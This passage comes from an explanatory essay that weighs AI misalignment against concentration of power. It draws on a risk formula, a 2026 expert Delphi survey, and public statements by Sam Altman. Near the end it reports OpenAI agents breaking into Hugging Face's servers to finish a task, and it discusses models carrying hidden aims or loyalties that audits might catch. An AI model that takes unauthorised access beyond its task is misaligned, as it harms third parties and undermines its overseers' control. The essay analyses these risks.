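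The number of holders could also shrink suddenly. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes an intelligence explosion so fast that the first project to build AGI can decide alone what the rest of the world gets. Nobody could force that project to publish its models or hand them to political leaders, though it could choose to. On this view, one of five companies with similar systems today could soon become the only holder, so it would be a mistake to keep using five in the estimate.

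The estimate also depends on the period each probability covers. The 2% in the example covers the whole time that the five holders have the AI. If each of them had a 2% chance *every year*, the total risk would reach about 61% after ten years, the same as for the more dangerous thousand.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats misalignment and the number of holders as unrelated, but competition connects them. Five competing companies may each spend less time on safety than one company with no rivals, so having more holders could make misalignment more likely. It could also make misalignment easier to catch, if the companies inspect one another's systems.

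The estimate also assumes, for simplicity, that holders cause no catastrophes with misaligned AI, though a system with some aims of its own could still help a terrorist. If holders were as dangerous in the half of misaligned cases that don't otherwise end in catastrophe as they are with aligned AI, the total for five holders would rise from 17.7% to 18.6%, and the highest total from 61% to 67%.

The formula also leaves out harm that no small group causes, such as a slow loss of human influence as companies and governments automate. Sienicki and Sienicki separate misalignment, harmful use, failures inside organisations and competition. They accept that these causes interact, but warn against combining them in one universal equation. This is a good reason not to treat the formula's totals as forecasts. The formula is more useful for finding out what two people disagree about. Someone who estimates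 the risk at 18% and someone who estimates it at 61% may agree about misalignment but differ greatly on how people will behave.

### What 272 experts expected

Nobody can measure these probabilities directly, but researchers have asked people who study the risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

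The study covered 24 risks. Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so 80 rated power centralization and 125 rated misalignment. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

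They did this once on the assumption that companies and governments would take no new measures against AI risks, and once on the assumption that they would take practical, cost-effective ones. The average chances of catastrophic harm by 2030 included:

| Risk | No new measures | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% |
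| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

With no new measures, power centralization ranked fourth for expected severity, at 3.47 out of 5. The three risks above it all scored 3.49, so the exact rank means very little. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to choose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralization. Only one risk, weapons and cyberattacks, was chosen more often, by 26.8%.

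The experts thought practical measures would help less against power centralization than against competition or misalignment. One of them called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to benefit from it. Engineers cannot fix a company's influence over the government the way they can try to fix a misaligned model.

These results are good evidence that many specialists take power centralization about as seriously as misalignment, but much weaker evidence that either has a nearly one-in-five chance of causing what most people would call a catastrophe. A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output. The study's definition of power centralization also included unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert could give it a high rating because a few companies might get very rich, without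 expecting anyone to seize a country.

The experts may also be more worried than most people who know about AI, because they chose to answer a survey about AI risk and each rated the risks they specialised in. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher chances of extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records. The average estimate for power centralization was also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 12% to 25%.

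One disaster could fall into several of these categories. "Dangerous capabilities", for instance, includes harm from malicious people as well as from misaligned systems. The figures therefore can't be put straight into the formula, and 18% and 17% can't be added to get a 35% chance that at least one of the two risks causes catastrophe.

The study also asked experts who was responsible for dealing with each risk. They gave the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They gave comparatively little to the companies that supply chips, cloud computing and data, even though a cloud company could cripple a project that depends on it. But the question didn't separate who should act from who could act, so it is hard to tell whether the experts thought cloud companies lacked the power to act or just the duty to.

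### The same release, three reactions

In July 2026 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a model about 75% larger than DeepSeek's V4 Pro. News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026) describes the reaction in the United States. Some officials called for restrictions on access to Chinese models. An open letter asked policymakers not to restrict open-weight models, and 32 companies and organisations soon signed it. The signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, and Google joined a little later. Anthropic was the only major developer that neither signed the letter nor publicly supported it.

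Commercial interests explain some of this. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic has never released an open model. But people with no money at stake can also want opposite things when a model like this is released.

Someone who fears terrorists and hackers will see many new holders of powerful AI whom nobody can cut off. Their remedy is to have only a few projects, guard the weights closely, and give the most dangerous abilities only to trusted people. In the formula, this person thinks each holder's chance of causing a catastrophe stays about the same as the number of holders grows.

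Someone who is afraid of presidents and chief executives will see new holders of powerful AI as people who might resist them. For this person, the remedy is to have many holders and give outsiders the means to check the powerful ones. For example, 80,000 Hours suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States, so that one government can't decide who runs advanced AI. Forethought wants companies' security to guard against their own senior executives as well as thieves. Vincent and colleagues propose that journalists, researchers and artists bargain collectively over the use of their work, which would give outsiders some power over AI companies. In terms of the formula, this person thinks each holder becomes much less dangerous when others have equally good AI.

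Somebody who mainly fears misalignment may not care much which of these people is right, because a system with aims of its own is dangerous whether it is published widely or guarded in one place. The remedy is to stop everyone from building such a system until researchers know how to do it safely. Stopping makes it less likely that anybody builds powerful AI soon and gives researchers time to reduce the chance of misalignment, but it doesn't change the risk from holders in the formula.

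Stopping everyone is hard because governments may not trust one another. Two governments could both prefer that neither races to build superintelligence, and still race if each expects the other to. An agreement would need inspections good enough to convince each side that the other has stopped. People who think such inspections are possible will find a halt much more attractive than people who don't, even if they agree about how dangerous the AI would be.

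A measure that restrains one group of insiders can help another seize power. 80,000 Hours points out that closer government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for company leaders to seize power, but could make it easier for government officials. Anyone proposing outside checks therefore needs to specify which outsiders would do the checking and who would oversee them.

### One guarded project

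Some people who fear outsiders or a reckless race would like to merge the leading projects into one. The case for this is strongest if powerful AI is coming anyway, because a sole developer would have no rivals to race. 80,000 Hours considers concentrated power one of the world's most pressing problems, but it lists two further benefits of it. If one country held all the power, there would be no war between great powers. If only one actor had the most dangerous abilities, far fewer people could use AI to make a biological weapon.

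*AI centralization and the One Ring* deliberately gives only the arguments against a single project, but it acknowledges that "decentralized development of AI may make it harder to coordinate" on high safety standards and that a single project might be the best available option. People who want a few good actors to control AI usually have particular actors in mind. When Altman proposed OpenAI to Musk, he argued more narrowly that somebody would build AI and it would be better if Google were not first.

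The formula gives how safe a single project would have to be for a merger to reduce the total risk. In the example with five holders, the total risk is about 18%. Suppose that merging them into one project ends the race between them and halves the chance of misalignment, from 20% to 10%. The merger then reduces the total risk as long as the single holder's chance of causing a catastrophe is below about 14%, which is seven times the 2% chance for each of the five.

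If the merger does nothing about misalignment, the limit falls to just under 10%. A single holder would probably be more dangerous, because no rival would have an equally good system to resist with. Nobody knows whether the chance would be 5% or 50%, and it would depend heavily on who ran the project and what rules bound them.

*Should there be just one western AGI project?*, another Forethought paper, examines this choice in detail and concludes that it is "very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad". Its best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that centralising would probably be bad because of power concentration.

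A merger might not fully end the race. American companies would no longer compete with each other, but China might speed up in response, and the single project might then hurry to stay ahead. The security benefits are also uncertain. Forethought notes that a central project would have fewer systems to protect and more resources to protect them with, but not necessarily fewer components that a spy could attack. It might also provoke larger and earlier attacks. Several projects could get some of the same protection if the government helped them with security.

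A government might also be able to centralise one stage of the work and leave the rest to competition. It could allow a single, closely watched project to do all the large-scale pre-training, and forbid it to sell anything to the public. Several companies would then turn the base model into products. This would end the domestic race to train ever-larger models and still give customers a choice. But the project would hold the most capable base model in the world, and somebody would have to make sure the project obeyed its restrictions.

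Forethought's report on coups advises governments to make any plan for a single project coup-proof, and to avoid centralisation altogether "unless it's necessary to reduce other risks". Almost everyone in this argument could accept that advice, because it leaves open when centralisation is necessary. Someone who expects a terrorist to use a published model to kill millions will think it already is, while someone who is more afraid of the president will think it never is. The advice is still useful because it requires supporters of a single project to show that safer measures, such as common rules for several projects, would not be enough.

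### Altman's warning about fear

In an interview with the podcaster David Senra on 23 August 2026, Sam Altman said he was worried that AI might escape human control, and also that a handful of companies or people might end up deciding how it changes society (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in*, 2026). He thought fear of the first could help bring about the second. He said some people are so nervous about the risks that they "feel a need to protect the world" and conclude that "we should trade off a lot of liberty for safety".

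Altman seems to argue that people who fear losing control of AI will accept strict limits on who may have it, and that these limits will leave a few companies or officials in charge, who will then be a danger themselves. SiliconANGLE took his remarks as a reference to Amodei, who wants more regulation, though Altman evidently didn't name him.

There is some evidence that fear of harm from AI gives a small number of people more say over everyone else's access to it. When the US government became afraid of what people might do with Claude Fable 5, it used export controls to decide who could have the model. Anthropic gives its strongest model only to users it trusts. Both restrictions were mostly responses to fears of hackers and other dangerous users, not of AI escaping human control.

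Fear has also made the industry *less* concentrated. Distrust of Google led to OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI led to Anthropic.

The argument that fear of misaligned AI can lead to dictatorship also applies to Altman's own side, because fear of dictatorship can lead to it too. 80,000 Hours warns that talking about power concentration could start a scramble for power, because people who think everyone else is trying to take control may try to take it first. This is a reason to be careful about remedies, but it doesn't show whether either fear is justified.

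According to News Anyway, Altman went further in another podcast that month, saying that every time humanity had traded liberty for safety, the result had been a long-term net loss. That is surely too strong. Biologists gave up some freedom when they paused and then regulated experiments on recombinant DNA, and it is hard to see how humanity lost by it. Altman doesn't seem to hold the rule consistently. In April, Altman (2026) wrote in OpenAI's *Our principles* that he could imagine periods when the company would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience".

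Altman's view of the danger has also changed. In a September 2025 interview with Tucker Carlson (The Singju Post, *Transcript*), he said he used to worry a lot about AI concentrating power in one or a few people or companies. By then he expected it to make a huge number of people more capable instead, though he added that his view might change again. In the April statement, he wrote that power over superintelligence would either be held by a few companies or be decentralised among people, and that the second would be much better. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* also describes the safer future as one "where power is broadly distributed".

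Altman has an obvious interest in this. OpenAI would lose some of its freedom under the rules he is warning about, and it keeps its own strongest models closed. NDTV's *Sam Altman On Why He Has Become A "Bad Guy" In The US* reports that he did at least include his own company when he told the podcaster Raj Shamani, "I don't think only us having it is good either". Someone who fears a single ruler would prefer several closed companies to one, but that would still not put power in the hands of ordinary people, who can use ChatGPT but can't decide what OpenAI trains next.

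The best reply to Altman's argument is that some limits on AI concentrate power much more than others. A body that inspects data centres to check that nobody is training a forbidden model has some power, but it doesn't need powerful AI of its own, just as nuclear inspectors don't need bombs. A government that bans everyone else's project and continues with its own would have far more power. Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* summarises a speech in which Altman himself said that the world may need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to coordinate on AI risks. Fear of losing control need not lead to dictatorship if people insist on limits that are enforced by inspectors.

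### Leaving out half of the estimate

In the interview with Shamani, Altman also described two ways AI could go badly wrong. One was that humanity loses control to AI systems and "can't get it back", as TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* quotes him. The other was that one person, company or country becomes far too powerful. These are close to the two parts of the formula, although a terrorist with a germ fits neither description. People who are very worried about one danger sometimes treat the other as a distraction.

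Who controls powerful AI would matter little if misalignment were almost certain, because a misaligned superintelligence would not obey Amodei, Musk or the Chinese government. But if five holders each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe with aligned AI, and misalignment ends in catastrophe half the time, the chance of misalignment has to be above about 63% before the holders account for less than a tenth of the total risk. Anyone who thinks misalignment is much less likely than that can't ignore who the holders are.

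Even if misalignment were that likely, and nobody might control the finished system, it would still matter who ran the project. Those people decide how long to test the system, whether to believe a worrying result, and whether to switch it on. If a more careful leader would halve the chance of misalignment in the example, putting that leader in charge would reduce the risk from misalignment by five percentage points.

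The opposite mistake is to think that misalignment doesn't matter because AI is a tool that somebody will always control, and that the only serious question is who controls it. In the example, a person who assumed that the AI would always obey would put the risk from five holders at under 10%, when it is about 18%. The mistake is much worse with the thousand very safe holders, where this person would estimate the risk at 1% instead of 11% and might think that finding trustworthy holders had solved the problem.

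There is already some evidence that AI systems don't always stay under control. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers to get information for a task, though nobody had told them to get it that way. TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says 'the world is right to be afraid'* quotes Altman calling it "obviously a terrifying incident". Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reports that he also said he suspected companies would from then on be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". This suggests he doesn't think being in charge of a company is enough to control its AI.

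The break-in is good evidence that the chance of misalignment is well above zero, at least in the sense of systems pursuing tasks in ways their makers did not intend. It is much weaker evidence about the chance that misalignment ends in catastrophe, since these agents were working to finish a task and did not try to take over anything larger. A more capable system might do more damage, but the incident doesn't show how much more.

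Someone who cares only about misalignment could also increase the risk from holders, because better alignment would remove a fear that might stop a plotter from relying on AI. Suppose new research cuts the chance of misalignment from 20% to 5%, but the five holders now trust their AI and each become twice as likely to cause a catastrophe. The total risk then rises from about 18% to 20%. These numbers are also invented, and a smaller change in the holders' behaviour would leave everyone safer. But the example shows why it matters whether an aligned system will do anything its holder asks or refuse to help with a coup.

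Some work, such as alignment audits, reduces both risks. In an audit, independent experts examine a model for aims it shouldn't have. They can catch aims that arose by accident in training and loyalties that a chief executive put there on purpose, without knowing beforehand which they are looking for. People who fear the AI and people who fear its owner can therefore both support the audit, though they will still disagree about whether to publish a model that passes or restrict access to it.
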